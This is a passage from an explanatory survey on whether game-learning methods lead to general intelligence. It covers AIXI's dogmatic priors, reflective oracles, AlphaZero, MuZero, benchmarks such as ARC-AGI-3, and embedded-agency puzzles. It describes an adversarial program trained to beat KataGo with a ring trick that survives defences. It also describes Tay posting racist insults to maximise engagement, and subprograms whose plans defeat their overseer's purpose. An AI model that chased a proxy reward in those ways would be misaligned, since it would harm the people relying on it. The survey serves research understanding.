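Hutter has called AIXI a mathematical "solution" of the AI problem, and the quotation marks are his. The description is fair if the problem was to state what an ideal learner would do. But an engineer can't learn from AIXI how to find a good program among $2^{100}$ candidates, and that search is most of the difficulty of building an intelligent machine.

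### An AIXI that is afraid to try anything

Another problem, which unlimited computation wouldn't remove, is that the length of a program depends on the universal computer that runs it. A program that takes 3 bits on one machine might take 300 on another.

This matters very little for pure prediction. Any universal computer can imitate any other given a translator program, so changing machines lengthens every program by at most the length of the translator, and therefore adds at most a fixed number of wrong predictions. A weather forecaster also sees tomorrow's weather whatever they predicted, so they can correct a bad starting assumption.

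An agent sees only the results of its own actions. In the two-button example, it tries the right button only if the number of presses left exceeds the odds against the second program. On a machine where that program is 20 bits long and the first is still 3, the odds are 131,072 to 1. An agent with 100,000 presses left would never press the right button, even if pressing it gave a reward of 1 every time.

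In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) proved that the effect can be far worse. Their construction works for any policy that a program can follow. They add a candidate environment that behaves exactly as AIXI would otherwise expect while the agent follows the policy. After the first departure from the policy, it gives zero reward forever. They call this going to hell, and they call the resulting weights a dogmatic prior.

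The agent can only find out that hell isn't real by disobeying. While it obeys, the hell environment makes the same predictions as the ordinary mixture of programs, so no observation counts against it. Suppose the weights are 100 to 1 in favour of hell. The agent then expects disobeying to bring at most 1/101 of the maximum reward, or about 0.0099. It will therefore obey as long as the policy's expected reward is above 0.01, which is true of almost any policy. In Leike and Hutter's example of predicting a sequence of bits, a dogmatic AIXI might settle for a policy that gets every third bit right, although guessing at random would get half right.

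Legg and Hutter's measure has the same weakness. An AIXI that uses one universal computer can score close to the minimum on a test that uses another. With some choices of computer, even a policy of doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had argued in 2000 that AIXI was "the most intelligent unbiased agent possible", but after these results he and Leike described it as a relative theory that depends on the choice of computer.

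Leike and Hutter accept the objection that the dogmatic machines are unnatural, but nobody has found a good definition of a natural one. Requiring short translation programs to and from a familiar machine doesn't help much. With the 100-to-1 weights, a dogmatic machine needs only 7 extra bits to run programs written for an ordinary machine. In the other direction, most of the extra bits describe the machine and the policy, and a policy like "do nothing" has a short description. The requirement also doesn't specify which machine counts as familiar.

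Another answer is to make the agent explore more, as Tor Lattimore did in 2013 with an agent called BayesExp. Whatever machine it uses, its average performance eventually gets close to the best still possible. This is a weak guarantee, because an agent stuck in an inescapable pit also does as well as it still can. BayesExp must also take actions that it calculates are very likely to be harmful or dangerous. Huxley's warning that nobody can learn from a fatal mistake applies here too. An agent may never discover the better button if it is too cautious, but trying every button may destroy it, and mathematics alone can't establish which buttons are safe.

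### When the other player is just as good

AIXI's list contains every program, but AIXI itself isn't a program. If two AIXIs play each other, neither has the other on its list, so AIXI isn't guaranteed to understand a player as capable as itself.

In 1993, the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied a version of this problem in which players repeat a known game, start with beliefs about each other's strategies, and update them by Bayes' rule. They proved that such players end up close to a Nash equilibrium if their beliefs contain a "grain of truth", meaning that each player gives a positive probability, however small, to what the others will actually do. The grain of truth problem is to find a large set of strategies that also contains the best replies of players who believe their opponents use strategies from that set.

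In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025), Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues describe a small solution from Kalai and Lehrer's work. Two players repeat the prisoner's dilemma, in which each gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Each believes the other will cooperate until some unknown round and then defect, and will respond to any earlier defection by defecting forever. A player who expects the other to defect at round 50 does best to defect at round 49. That plan also has the form "cooperate until some round, then defect", so each player's beliefs include what the other really does. But this works for only one game and a very narrow set of plans.

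A larger set leads to a loop. *Reflective Oracles* (2015) explains that a program can usually predict another by running it, but if program A runs B while B runs A, neither ever finishes. A perfect predictor would also let a program predict its own output and then do the opposite, as with Wolpert's machine and its lamp.

The solution is an imaginary device called a reflective oracle. A program can use it to check whether another program's chance of giving a particular output is above a given threshold, and that other program may use the oracle too. The oracle answers yes if the chance is above the threshold and no if it is below. If the two are equal, it may answer at random.

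Suppose a program asks the oracle, "Is my chance of printing heads more than half?" and then prints tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If the chance were more than half, the oracle would always answer yes, and the program would never print heads. If it were less than half, the oracle would always answer no, and the program would always print heads. Both cases are contradictory, so the chance must be exactly half. The oracle is then allowed to answer at random, and it says yes half the time. This avoids the paradox because the oracle never has to predict an individual result.

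In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein used these oracles to replace AIXI's list with a list of all programs that may consult a particular reflective oracle. One of these programs can carry out the best policy for an agent that starts with this list, so the list includes that policy. Leike's thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), concludes that the agent keeps a grain of truth even when its environment contains other equally powerful agents.

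The 2016 work already covered unknown games. Its players use Thompson sampling. They pick one candidate environment at random, weighted by current probability, play the best policy for it for a while, and then pick again. In the two-button example, such a player would start with the longer program one time in five, and so would try the right button. The players don't need to know the game, how many opponents they have, or even that they have any. As play continues, the probability that each is playing almost the best reply to the others approaches 1.

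Wyeth and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, found that the earlier paper hadn't correctly proved a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's original problem, in which the repeated game is known and the players only follow Bayes' rule. They supplied that proof and extended the oracles to handle more than two possible outputs, which makes the result for unknown games cleaner. In matching pennies, their Bayesian players learn to choose heads and tails about equally often if they care mainly about the next round. They randomise without being told to, because heads and tails become exactly equal in value and the oracle breaks the tie at random.

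That exact tie looks fragile. In 2001, Dean Foster and Peyton Young proved that adding a tiny random amount to each payoff almost always prevents players from learning to predict each other. One side of the coin becomes slightly better, so a rational player stops randomising, and an opponent who learned this could exploit it. Wyeth and colleagues avoid the theorem because their programs can't represent arbitrary real numbers as payoffs. The oracle can also choose the missing outputs of programs that never finish so that the values are equal. This reply is valid for their set of games, but it relies on precision that no real player has.

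A program can approximate some reflective oracles by revising its answers until they settle on the right ones, but it can't in general tell when they are close enough. The theorems also don't bound how long the players will take to reach good play.

All the players must also use the same oracle, which Wyeth and colleagues say is hard to justify. They suggest this might be reasonable for members of a common culture, who have similar ways of guessing what others will do. Two strangers, or two competing companies' programs, would have less reason to share an oracle.

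## From 2013: programs that learn games, first one at a time and then unfamiliar ones

Nobody can run AIXI, so evidence for the method reading has to come from simpler learners. In 2013, the London company DeepMind built one that played games on the Atari 2600, a console from the 1970s. The program received the screen image and the score, and sent back joystick moves. It used a neural network to estimate how many points each move would eventually bring, and corrected these estimates as it played. The program learned seven games, three of them at an expert level, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). But DeepMind trained a separate network for each game, so the network that mastered Breakout had no training in Pong.

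### How AlphaZero teaches itself

AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess in which players can put captured pieces back on the board. Silver, Hubert and colleagues gave it the rules of each game but no human games to study and no advice about strategy (*Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, 2017).

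Its neural network takes a position and returns a probability for each move, which serves as a first guess about what to play. It also returns a value between −1 (a certain loss) and +1 (a certain win). The network's settings are random at the start, so neither output is useful yet.

The program improves on the first guess by searching. Before each move of a training game, it runs 800 simulations, each following one line of play from the present position. At every position along the line, it picks the move with the highest value of

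$$Q + 1.25 \times P \times \frac{\sqrt{N_{\text{all}}}}{1 + N}$$

Here $Q$ is the average value the search has found after that move, $P$ is the network's probability for it, $N$ is the number of simulations that have tried it, and $N_{\text{all}}$ is the total for all moves from that position. The 1.25 rises very slowly as simulations accumulate. The first term favours moves that have worked well, and the second favours moves to which the network gives a high probability but which the search has barely tried.

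Suppose 16 simulations have gone through a position with three moves. The network gave the first move a probability of 0.7, and 12 of the simulations took it, with an average value of 0.1. The second move has a probability of 0.2, three visits and an average value of 0.3. The third has a probability of 0.1, one visit and an average value of −0.2. The formula gives the moves scores of about 0.37, 0.55 and 0.05, so the next simulation takes the second move, although the network gave the first a higher probability.

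When a simulation reaches a position new to the search, the network estimates the position's value, so the program doesn't need to play the game out. The program then includes this estimate in the averages for the moves that led there.

After the search, the program plays a move, favouring those it visited most. It plays both sides in this way until the game ends, and then it updates the network. If the search visited the three moves 200, 560 and 40 times, its verdict is 25, 70 and 5 per cent, compared with the network's first guess of 70, 20 and 10. Training moves the guess closer to the verdict, and moves the predicted value closer to the actual result, by reducing

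$$(z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi} \cdot \log \mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

where $z$ is the result, $v$ the predicted value, $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ the search's verdict and $\mathbf{p}$ the network's guess. The last term keeps the network's settings, $\theta$, from growing too large. If the network predicted 0.2 and the player won, the first term is 0.64. The second term is about 1.33, and would fall to about 0.75 if the guess matched the verdict exactly. A better guess lets the next search concentrate on better moves, and that search gives the network a better target.

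Silver and colleagues then had their program play 100-game matches against Stockfish and Elmo, champion programs for chess and shogi, and against AlphaGo Zero, an earlier DeepMind program for Go.

| Game | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Stockfish | 28 | 72 | 0 |
| Shogi | Elmo | 90 | 2 | 8 |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, after three days of training | 60 | 0 | 40 |

AlphaZero examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while Stockfish examined 70 million. Critics objected that the match had handicapped Stockfish by giving it little memory and a fixed minute for every move. DeepMind ran a longer match under more normal conditions for the 2018 version of the paper in *Science*. AlphaZero won 155 of the 1,000 games and lost 6.

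This is much better evidence for the method reading than Deep Blue was, because the program found the chess knowledge for itself. During training it discovered the twelve openings people play most often. But it learned from about 44 million games against itself, roughly a hundred times as many as a person could play at 20 games a day for 60 years.

AlphaZero is also less general than its single name suggests, because Silver and colleagues trained a separate network for each of its three games. *Learning to Play* (2026) points out that people also designed the network's input and output to suit each game's board and moves. Programs in Stanford's General Game Playing Competition have to generate their inputs and outputs automatically from a written description of the rules. They are more general in this respect, though AlphaZero plays far better.

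### Doubts in 2018

The computer scientist Pedro Domingos told Quanta Magazine that "games are a very, very unusual thing," and he doubted that AlphaZero's ideas would carry over easily to other problems. The researchers in the article gave several reasons for doubt, and some have since held up better than others.

Noam Brown, whose poker program had beaten professionals, said that most strategic situations in the real world involve hidden information, unlike chess and Go. This turned out to be a weak objection to learning from games in general, because programs also succeeded at games with hidden information. Poker is one such game, and in 2019 DeepMind's AlphaStar reached the top level of another, StarCraft II, a war game in which each player sees only part of the map, though AlphaStar started by imitating human players.

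Domingos was more worried about how to define the score. AlphaZero gets +1 for a win, but a driverless car needs a goal that covers arriving promptly, obeying the law and not risking lives. His example of a system with a bad goal was Tay, a Microsoft chatbot meant to engage people on Twitter. Tay posted racist insults because they drew a lot of engagement, and Microsoft took it offline in less than a day.

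Chelsea Finn, who worked on robots, objected that all these results came from settings that a computer can simulate perfectly. Of the objections, this one mattered most for AlphaZero itself, because its search depends on computing exactly what the board will look like after each move. A robot screwing on a bottle cap can't predict the results of its movements that exactly.

Stein (2018), in *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World*, agreed that exact simulation was hopeless outside games but thought a robot might not need it. Someone leaving an unfamiliar building can guess that a bathroom is probably a dead end without predicting the colour of its tiles. He and his colleagues gave a simulated robot a similarly simplified picture. Each possible move was to head for one edge of the area it had already seen, and a learned model estimated the chance that this edge led to the goal. The robot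 could then search through a small tree of moves, much as AlphaZero does, and it wasted less time in offices. But the researchers had turned this one problem into a game by deciding what counted as a move, and Stein admitted that the same picture would be useless for washing dishes.

### MuZero learns a model of the game

DeepMind's next program, MuZero, learned its own simplified model of each game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) describes its three connected neural networks, called the representation, dynamics and prediction functions. The representation function turns recent boards or screens into a list of numbers called a hidden state. The dynamics function takes a hidden state and a hypothetical move, and returns the next hidden state and a prediction of the immediate reward. The prediction function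 does the same job as AlphaZero's network, but works from a hidden state instead of a real position.

Suppose MuZero is evaluating a jump in a video game. AlphaZero's method would need a simulator to calculate the result. MuZero instead feeds the jump into its dynamics function, then can simulate another move from the hidden state the function returns. During training, MuZero follows a recorded stretch of play for five steps and compares its predictions with the actual rewards, the moves its search favored, and how well the game later went.

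MuZero's hidden state does not have to resemble the screen. If the colour of a wall never affects the score or the best move, MuZero can leave it out. This partly answers Dreyfus's objection that somebody must decide beforehand what is relevant, because the program learns this from rewards. But it can only learn what is relevant to the score that people gave it.

AlphaZero's search used the rules to find the next position, list the legal moves and recognise the end of a game. MuZero's search uses a learned model for all three. MuZero is still given the legal moves for the actual position, and the real game still enforces the rules and provides the result. MuZero can therefore learn to play without a description of the rules, but it needs a game that it can play over and over.

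It matched AlphaZero in chess and shogi and slightly surpassed it in Go. It also learned all 57 games in a standard Atari collection, again one at a time. Its median score was 2,041 per cent, on a scale where random play counts as 0 and a human tester as 100 per cent. It used 20 billion frames per game, more than ten years of continuous play at the console's normal speed. A version that reused old experience needed only about 39 days' worth of frames per game and reached a median of 731 per cent.

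Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, had told Quanta Magazine that a learned model differs hugely from a perfect one, especially when reality is complex. MuZero's results support him in part. In Go, searching with the learned model worked as well as searching with the real rules, even when MuZero searched for a hundred times as long as it had in training. In Atari games, more search stopped helping after about 100 simulations, perhaps because the learned model was less accurate there than in Go.

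In 2022, DeepMind used MuZero to choose settings for compressing YouTube videos, and reported that it reduced the data needed by an average of 4 per cent. The engineers counted an attempt as a win if it beat the program's past attempts and as a loss if it did worse. This shows that the method can work outside games once someone has turned a task into a game. Quanta Magazine had suggested that a program might also learn how proteins fold in this way, by playing against its own best score. DeepMind's AlphaFold made a major advance on that problem in 2020, but it learned mainly from protein structures that scientists had already measured.

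### Beating a champion with a ring of stones

A program that plays Go far better than any human may still not understand the game. In 2022, a group that included Tony Wang and Adam Gleave tested this by training a program only to beat KataGo, a Go program that anyone can download and that learns in much the same way as AlphaZero. The new program won more than 97 per cent of its games against KataGo playing at superhuman strength.

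The attacker is a poor Go player that amateurs can beat. It lets KataGo surround a small group of stones, then surrounds the ring that KataGo's own stones have formed. A human player would see the danger, but KataGo tends to treat the ring as safe until it is too late to save it. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur in the research group, learned the method and won 14 of 15 games without a computer's help.

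In 2024, some of the same researchers tested three defences by training new attackers against each. KataGo's developers had added ring positions to its training, but a new attacker still won 91 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained attackers and defenders in turn for several rounds, and a new attacker won 81 per cent of its games against the final defender. Finally, they replaced KataGo's neural network with a different type, a vision transformer, and an attacker beat it 78 per cent of the time. The defences often stopped the attack used in training, but not a new variation on it.

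The likely explanation is that self-play covers only the positions that come up between strong copies of the program. There was no reason for a copy of KataGo to build an odd ring, so KataGo learned little about rings. A defender of the method reading can reply that people have blind spots too, such as optical illusions, but someone who loses to the ring trick twice will probably avoid it in the third game. KataGo's network doesn't change between games, so the same trick works again. Practice at meeting new situations might help with this, even if ten thousand times more practice at ordinary Go doesn't.

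### From one game to hundreds of thousands

DeepMind tried that kind of practice in 2021 with XLand, a system that generates simple three-dimensional worlds and games to play in them. The agents have a first-person view and receive a description of the goal, such as holding a purple cube or seeing an opponent without being seen. Each of the final agents trained for 200 billion steps on about 700,000 different games in 4,000 worlds. The training system kept adjusting which games they played so that the games were neither too easy nor too hard.

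The agents then earned some reward in all but a handful of the new generated tasks, and those few were impossible even for people. They also made progress at games such as hide and seek, which DeepMind's researchers had written by hand and left out of training. Earning some reward can take little skill, since an agent can sometimes reach a goal by moving things around until the reward arrives. But one network played many games, which no single AlphaZero or MuZero network had done.

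A 2023 successor, AdA ("adaptive agent"), also faced hidden rules. In its tasks, touching one object to another might turn both into something new, and the agent might have to discover this before it could make the object that brought the reward. It got several attempts at each task. Its network stayed the same throughout, so it could improve only by remembering earlier attempts. In effect, it had learned how to learn, and DeepMind reported that it adapted to new tasks within minutes, about as fast as people did.

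*Language and Thought* (2025) argues that game-playing programs lack general reasoning because they need hundreds of hours of play at each game, far more than people need. It says this verdict would change if a system could learn almost any existing video game to a human standard with a human amount of practice. AdA learned that quickly, but only in one kind of world, with the same body, the same physics and the same few types of object. Its results show that practice on many games can produce fast learning of new, closely related ones, which supports the method reading but does not settle it.

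### Whether games teach anything else

General intelligence would require skills learned in games to carry over to other tasks. Language models make this easier to study, because the same model can play poker in words and then take a mathematics test.

In 2025, a group that included Bo Liu and Leon Guertler published SPIRAL, which trains a language model by self-play at simple two-player games. One was Kuhn poker, a form of poker with only a jack, a queen and a king. Each player puts in one chip and gets one card, and either may bet one more. A player who holds the queen and faces a bet can call, paying one chip for a chance to win the three in the pot. If $q$ is the chance that the other player has the king, calling is worth $3(1-q) - q = 3 - 4q$ chips more than folding on average, so calling is better when $q$ is below three quarters.

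Training on this game alone improved Qwen3-4B-Base, a small model from the Chinese company Alibaba, by 8.6 per cent on mathematics tests and 8.4 per cent on tests of general reasoning. The tests contained no poker. Training the model to copy 25,000 games by expert players helped less. The group thought habits such as calculating expected values and considering cases one by one had carried over.

Another 2025 study, *Spurious Rewards*, by a group that included Rulin Shao, trained an earlier Qwen model on mathematics problems and gave it rewards at random. The model's score on a mathematics test still rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points when the rewards were for correct answers. The random rewards apparently brought out habits the model already had, and they often did nothing for models from other companies. So a gain in a Qwen model after poker doesn't show that poker taught it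 anything. A later version of the SPIRAL study also reports gains in Meta's Llama models, which makes this explanation less likely for those results. But a larger model that had already learned to reason from other training gained only 2 per cent, so games may partly be a substitute for exercises that work just as well.

The transfer may be stronger between tasks that are more alike. Hu, Huo and colleagues (2026) built *lmgame-Bench*, a test made from six popular games, and found that training a model on one game improved its play at others and its performance on some planning tasks. This is encouraging for the method reading, but planning tasks have stated goals and listed moves, so they are already close to games.

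### Why new video games are hard

Togelius and his colleagues argued in a 2026 paper that the victories of game-playing programs give a misleading picture of progress, because the programs fail at unfamiliar games. NYU's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises the paper's discussion of three kinds of system. Reinforcement learning produces programs that are expert at one game but brittle, as Togelius had described in 2022. Search of the kind used in chess is more general, but it needs fast and accurate simulation, which most modern video games can't provide. Language models are trained on a great deal of text about games but have had little practice at playing them.

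Togelius updated an older game-playing test so that it could be used on language models, and said of them in NYU's *Why Are Large Language Models so Terrible at Video Games?*: "They fail. They absolutely suck. All of them." When a language model does beat a well-known game, the paper points out, it usually relies on a harness, the software around the model that describes the screen to it, stores its notes and carries out its moves. People who write a harness for one particular game have done some of the playing for the model.

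Good games also suit the people who play them. Popular Science's *Humans can still beat AI at video games* explains that players already have years of experience with objects, so they don't have to learn what a jump is. The article compares a learning program that needed four million key presses, or about 37 hours of play, to finish a game with a person who usually works out new mechanics in under 10 hours. That difference is smaller than the paper's general argument suggests. The comparison also isn't quite fair, because finishing a game is harder than working out its mechanics.

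The paper proposes testing whether a program can play and win any of the top 100 games on Steam or Apple's App Store, without having trained on them and in about the time a person would need. Togelius and his colleagues wrote that researchers were "nowhere near solving and not even seriously attempting" this. *AI GameStore* (February 2026) attempted something similar with 100 simplified versions of popular games. The best model reached 8.5 per cent of the median human score.

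The paper explains why the same models are so good at programming by treating it as a game with clear rules, a definite goal and quick feedback, since a program either runs and passes its tests or fails with an error message. Models have trained heavily on this game. That supports a limited version of the method reading, in which the methods work wherever a task has these features and enough practice material. But the description fits fixing a failed test better than deciding what a hospital's software should do, a decision nobody has written tests for.

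*An LLM Beat NetHack* (Kenny, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat NetHack, a notoriously difficult dungeon game, on 21 September 2026. The previous winter, Kenny had written a harness by hand and watched models struggle. This time the model wrote its own harness and won on its third attempt, after 37,140 turns. This weakens the objection that people do the work by building the harness, but not the claim about unseen games, because NetHack is decades old, players have written about it at length, and the model could consult its source code.

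### Games without instructions

Tests with new games differ in how much information the player gets. Verma, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring General Intelligence*, had a language model invent games and write them as code, then trained opponents for each game by self-play. The models under test received the rules in words, the current board and a list of legal moves. The better reasoning models of early 2025 won about a third of their games. This tests whether a model can turn rules into strategy, but the model doesn't have to discover the rules.

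ARC-AGI-3, a test that the non-profit ARC Prize released in March 2026, consists of 135 small puzzle games on a coloured grid. The player can press a few keys and sometimes click on a cell, but gets no explanation of what these actions do or how to win. In one early example, the player moves a block through a maze and has to work out that they must change the shape of a key until it matches a lock. Later levels add complications, so the player has to use what they learned in earlier ones.

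ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, said in Scientific American's *AI’s Achilles Heel* that a single question and answer can't test whether someone explores, plans or works out what the goal is. His team tried the games on people first so that the test would contain only games people can solve. The human baseline of 100 per cent is therefore partly by design and doesn't mean that every person beats every game. The score also depends on how many actions an agent uses compared with people, so an agent that wins after long trial and error gets much less credit than one that learns the game quickly.

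On this scale, the best of the leading models scored 0.50 per cent at the release in March, which seemed to confirm what Togelius had said. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 scored 30.16 per cent in July. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7 per cent in September on ARC Prize's Standard harness, at a cost of $26,000, according to the organisation's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. These scores come from games that ARC Prize doesn't publish, so a model can't have read the solutions online.

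On the same day, Astra scored 99.9 per cent with a different harness, the Provider Adapter. The news site EconoTimes (2026) notes that OpenAI's announcement highlighted this higher figure. The two harnesses handle memory differently. The Standard harness works the same way for every company's models and lets a model select notes to carry forward. The Provider Adapter uses OpenAI's features for managing a model's memory over a long session.

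An earlier experiment shows how much this can matter. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported the effect of two settings on an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. One let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves. The other, called compaction, condensed a long history when space ran out. In one game, no leading model had got past the first level on the official harness, but GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels with the new settings.

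A person who forgot their reasoning after every move would also do badly at these games, so it is reasonable to count memory as part of the player. The 99.9 per cent is then a fair measure of what OpenAI's whole system can do, but the 62.7 per cent is better for comparing models, since every company's model gets the same help. Neither figure alone shows how much of the improvement since March came from better general reasoning rather than practice on similar games, because companies could have trained their models on the example games that ARC Prize published, or on imitations of them.

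High scores also don't guarantee that a model is more useful. In *AI #197*, from December 2026, the newsletter writer thezvi judged that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, was more intelligent but had got worse in many practical ways, though this is only one user's impression.

### What the designers still supply

The ARC-AGI-3 results are strong evidence against the view that machines can learn only games whose rules they know or have practised millions of times. Their support for the method reading is less clear, because Astra didn't start from random play as AlphaZero did. It had already learned about things like keys, locks and mazes from human writing. Programs that learned only by playing games have come nowhere near Astra's range, so game-learning methods may be necessary for general intelligence but not sufficient.

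The games are also less open-ended than their lack of instructions suggests. The player has to discover the goal, but a designer chose it, and the screen shows when a level is complete. The designer also chose a handful of controls, put everything that matters on one grid, and let the player start again after a mistake. Trials showed that people could solve each puzzle.

In Push to Talk's *To Prove We Haven't Reached AGI*, Kamradt says that "the ultimate environment is reality". ARC-AGI-3 is closer to reality than chess is, because nobody explains the rules to the player. But someone who inherits a failing restaurant has no full list of options. They can change the menu, move to another street, retrain the cook or close the business. Nobody has checked that the restaurant can be saved, and as Millgram would expect, the owner may decide after a year that saving it was the wrong goal.

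## From 2018: a player who is part of the game

A person who fails a level of ARC-AGI-3 can start it again, because nothing in the puzzle can affect them. But a failing restaurant affects its owner. Long hours tire her and make her decisions worse, and the restaurant's losses come out of the money she lives on.

In *Embedded Agency*, Demski and Garrabrant (2019) explain this difference with two characters. Both researchers worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and first published the material as illustrated posts in 2018. The first character, Alexei, is playing a video game, which he sees only through the screen and affects only through the controller. He can hold the whole game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. AIXI, the ideal agent that starts with every program as a hypothesis, is a player like Alexei.

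Emmy's game is real life, and she is inside it. Unlike Alexei, she has no fixed channels for input and output, is smaller than her world, can reason about herself and change herself, and is made of the same kind of parts as everything around her. Demski and Garrabrant warn that these differences overlap. For example, a world much larger than Emmy might contain a copy of her, and then it is unclear whether she controls one body or two.

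### What Bob can tell about Alice

A card game shows how information can leak through an unlisted channel. Alice draws a card that is equally likely to be high or low, and she may show it to Bob. Bob then states a probability $p$ that the card is high. Alice pays $p^2$ dollars, so she wants $p$ to be small. Bob pays $p^2$ if the card is low and $(1-p)^2$ if it is high, so he does best by stating the probability he believes.

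Suppose Alice draws a low card. If she shows it, $p$ is 0 and she pays nothing. But Bob is good at working out how Alice thinks. If she is the kind of person who shows low cards, he will infer that a card she doesn't show is high, and she will pay a dollar. This policy costs her 50 cents on average. If she never shows a card, Bob says 1/2 and she pays 25 cents every time.

So the value of showing a low card depends on what Alice would have done with a high one. A game theorist can describe this by giving Alice an earlier move, in which she commits to a policy before she sees the card. A proposal called updateless decision theory applies this idea to every decision, telling an agent to do whatever its earlier self would have wanted to commit to. But Demski and Garrabrant point out that this only makes sense if the earlier self can foresee every situation, which nobody can do in one of Savage's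 large worlds.

### The five-and-ten problem

Reasoning about oneself can cause trouble even in a choice between a five-dollar bill and a ten-dollar bill. In Demski and Garrabrant's example, the agent is a program that knows its own code. It also knows the code of its universe, which simply pays out whichever bill the agent takes. Before choosing, the agent spends a long time searching for a proof of a statement of this form:

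"If the agent takes the 5, it gets $x$, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets $y$."

The agent takes the 5 if it finds a proof in which $x$ is larger than $y$, and otherwise takes the 10. If it searches for long enough, it takes the 5, even though the 10 pays more and the rule looks safe.

The trouble starts with the meaning of "if" in formal logic. A statement "if A, then B" is false only when A is true and B is false. So "if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0" is true whenever the agent doesn't take the 10, regardless of what the 10 would have paid. Let P be the statement "If the agent takes the 5, it gets 5, and if the agent takes the 10, it gets 0." The argument then goes as follows:

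1. Suppose P has a proof. Given enough time, the agent finds it (or another proof that favours the 5) and takes the 5.
2. The agent then gets 5, so the first half of P is true. It doesn't take the 10, so the second half is true as well.
3. Therefore, if P has a proof, P is true. The agent can prove this too, because it knows both programs.
4. According to a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system of this kind that can prove "if P has a proof, P is true" can also prove P.
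5. So P does have a proof, and the agent takes the 5.

The agent takes the 5 because it can prove that taking the 10 leads to 0. That statement is true, but only because the agent takes the 5. More thinking doesn't help, since an agent that gave up early would have taken the 10 by default.

Demski and Garrabrant admit that they rigged the example slightly by making the 10 the default. An agent that acts on the first proof it finds, whichever bill it favours, will take the 10 here because the proof for the 10 is very short. But in a universe whose code is harder to predict, that proof is longer, while the misleading proof for the 5 is about the same length, so the agent may find the misleading one first.

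Using probabilities doesn't solve the problem. An agent that is certain it will take the 5 can't calculate its chance of getting 10 dollars given that it takes the 10, because that means dividing zero by zero. If it is only almost certain, it can do the calculation, but the answer may be silly. In one of Demski and Garrabrant's examples, an agent always turns left and thinks it would turn right only if a cosmic ray had damaged its circuits, so it expects turning right to go badly.

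A better remedy is to make the agent try every action occasionally, at moments it can't predict. If it picks a bill at random 2 per cent of the time, then in 1,000 rounds it will take the 10 about ten times and see what it pays. Programs that learn games by trial and error also try moves they don't think are best, so the five-and-ten problem does little to undermine the method reading. But random trials can mislead an agent whose character other people can judge. Suppose an excellent judge of character is interviewing someone for a job as a security guard. A single random theft might bring the guard money and no punishment, whereas being the sort of person who steals would keep them from being hired. The random trial therefore doesn't show what happens to a habitual thief.

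People take the 10 without difficulty, and Demski and Garrabrant don't expect future machines to struggle with the choice. They think the example exposes a gap in the theory of choice. The best move is the one that would turn out better than the others, but in a world that contains the player, only one of the moves ever happens. This is most awkward for the physics reading, because the laws of physics have no separate input for a move. Someone describing the problem from outside can easily write down the payoff for taking each bill, but only after separating the agent from the rest of the universe.

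### Trusting tomorrow's version

Emmy can also rewrite herself, so she has to judge whether a later version of herself will act well. As MIRI's *New paper* (2014) explains, Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares found that simple methods for judging this with formal logic fail in one of two ways.

Suppose an agent has to press a button once, on any day it likes. Each morning it waits if it can prove that a later version of itself will press the button. If it trusts the proofs of tomorrow's version, it can reason that tomorrow's version will either press the button or have a proof that a later one will. So it waits, and every later version waits for the same reason. Fallenstein and Soares called this the procrastination paradox. An agent can avoid the paradox by refusing to trust any reasoner that uses the same logic as itself, but then it can't approve even an obviously harmless change to its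 own code.

Alexei doesn't have these worries because he can treat himself as a single unchanging thing. Emmy is made of parts that can work against her. For example, if she sets up a subprogram to make money for some larger purpose, it may produce plans that make money but defeat that purpose.

### A head smaller than the world

A complete model of Emmy's world would have to include a complete model of Emmy. That model would be as big as she is, and would leave no room in her head for anything else. Her list of hypotheses therefore can't contain the exact truth. (Wolpert's theorem sets a separate limit, since it applies however large the device is.)

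One Bayesian guarantee still holds, even if every hypothesis on the agent's list is false. If the agent gives a hypothesis a starting probability of 1/32, its total prediction error, measured in bits, will never be more than 5 bits greater than that of someone who relied on that hypothesis from the beginning, because $\log_2 32 = 5$.

Other guarantees fail. Suppose an agent considers only two hypotheses about a coin: that it lands heads one time in three, or two times in three. The agent starts with even odds between them, but the coin is fair. Each head doubles the odds in favour of the second hypothesis, and each tail halves them. When heads are ahead by ten, which is not unusual after 100 tosses, the odds are 1,024 to 1 in favour of the second hypothesis, which is false. Later, tails will be ahead by ten, and the agent will be just as confident in the first hypothesis, which is also false.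 With a fair coin, these swings never stop. The agent's predictions will never be more than 1 bit worse in total than those of the better hypothesis, but this guarantee is of little use when both hypotheses are bad.

Adding a third hypothesis, that the coin is fair, would fix this example. But an agent smaller than its world can't include the true hypothesis about everything at once. Demski and Garrabrant note that when none of an agent's hypotheses is true, its probabilities may also fail to match how often things happen, its estimates of averages may be far off, and it may misidentify what causes what.

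Demski and Garrabrant object that AIXI gets its results by being far bigger than any world it plays in, so we can't use it to explain how a small player in a big world should think. Their objection isn't that nobody can run AIXI, since a theorist can learn a lot from a machine that nobody could build. A defender can reply that an approximately correct hypothesis is often good enough. That seems true for much of daily life, and Demski and Garrabrant agree that we can learn something about such cases from AIXI, but the reply doesn't help with the five-and-ten problem.

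### Learning that never finishes

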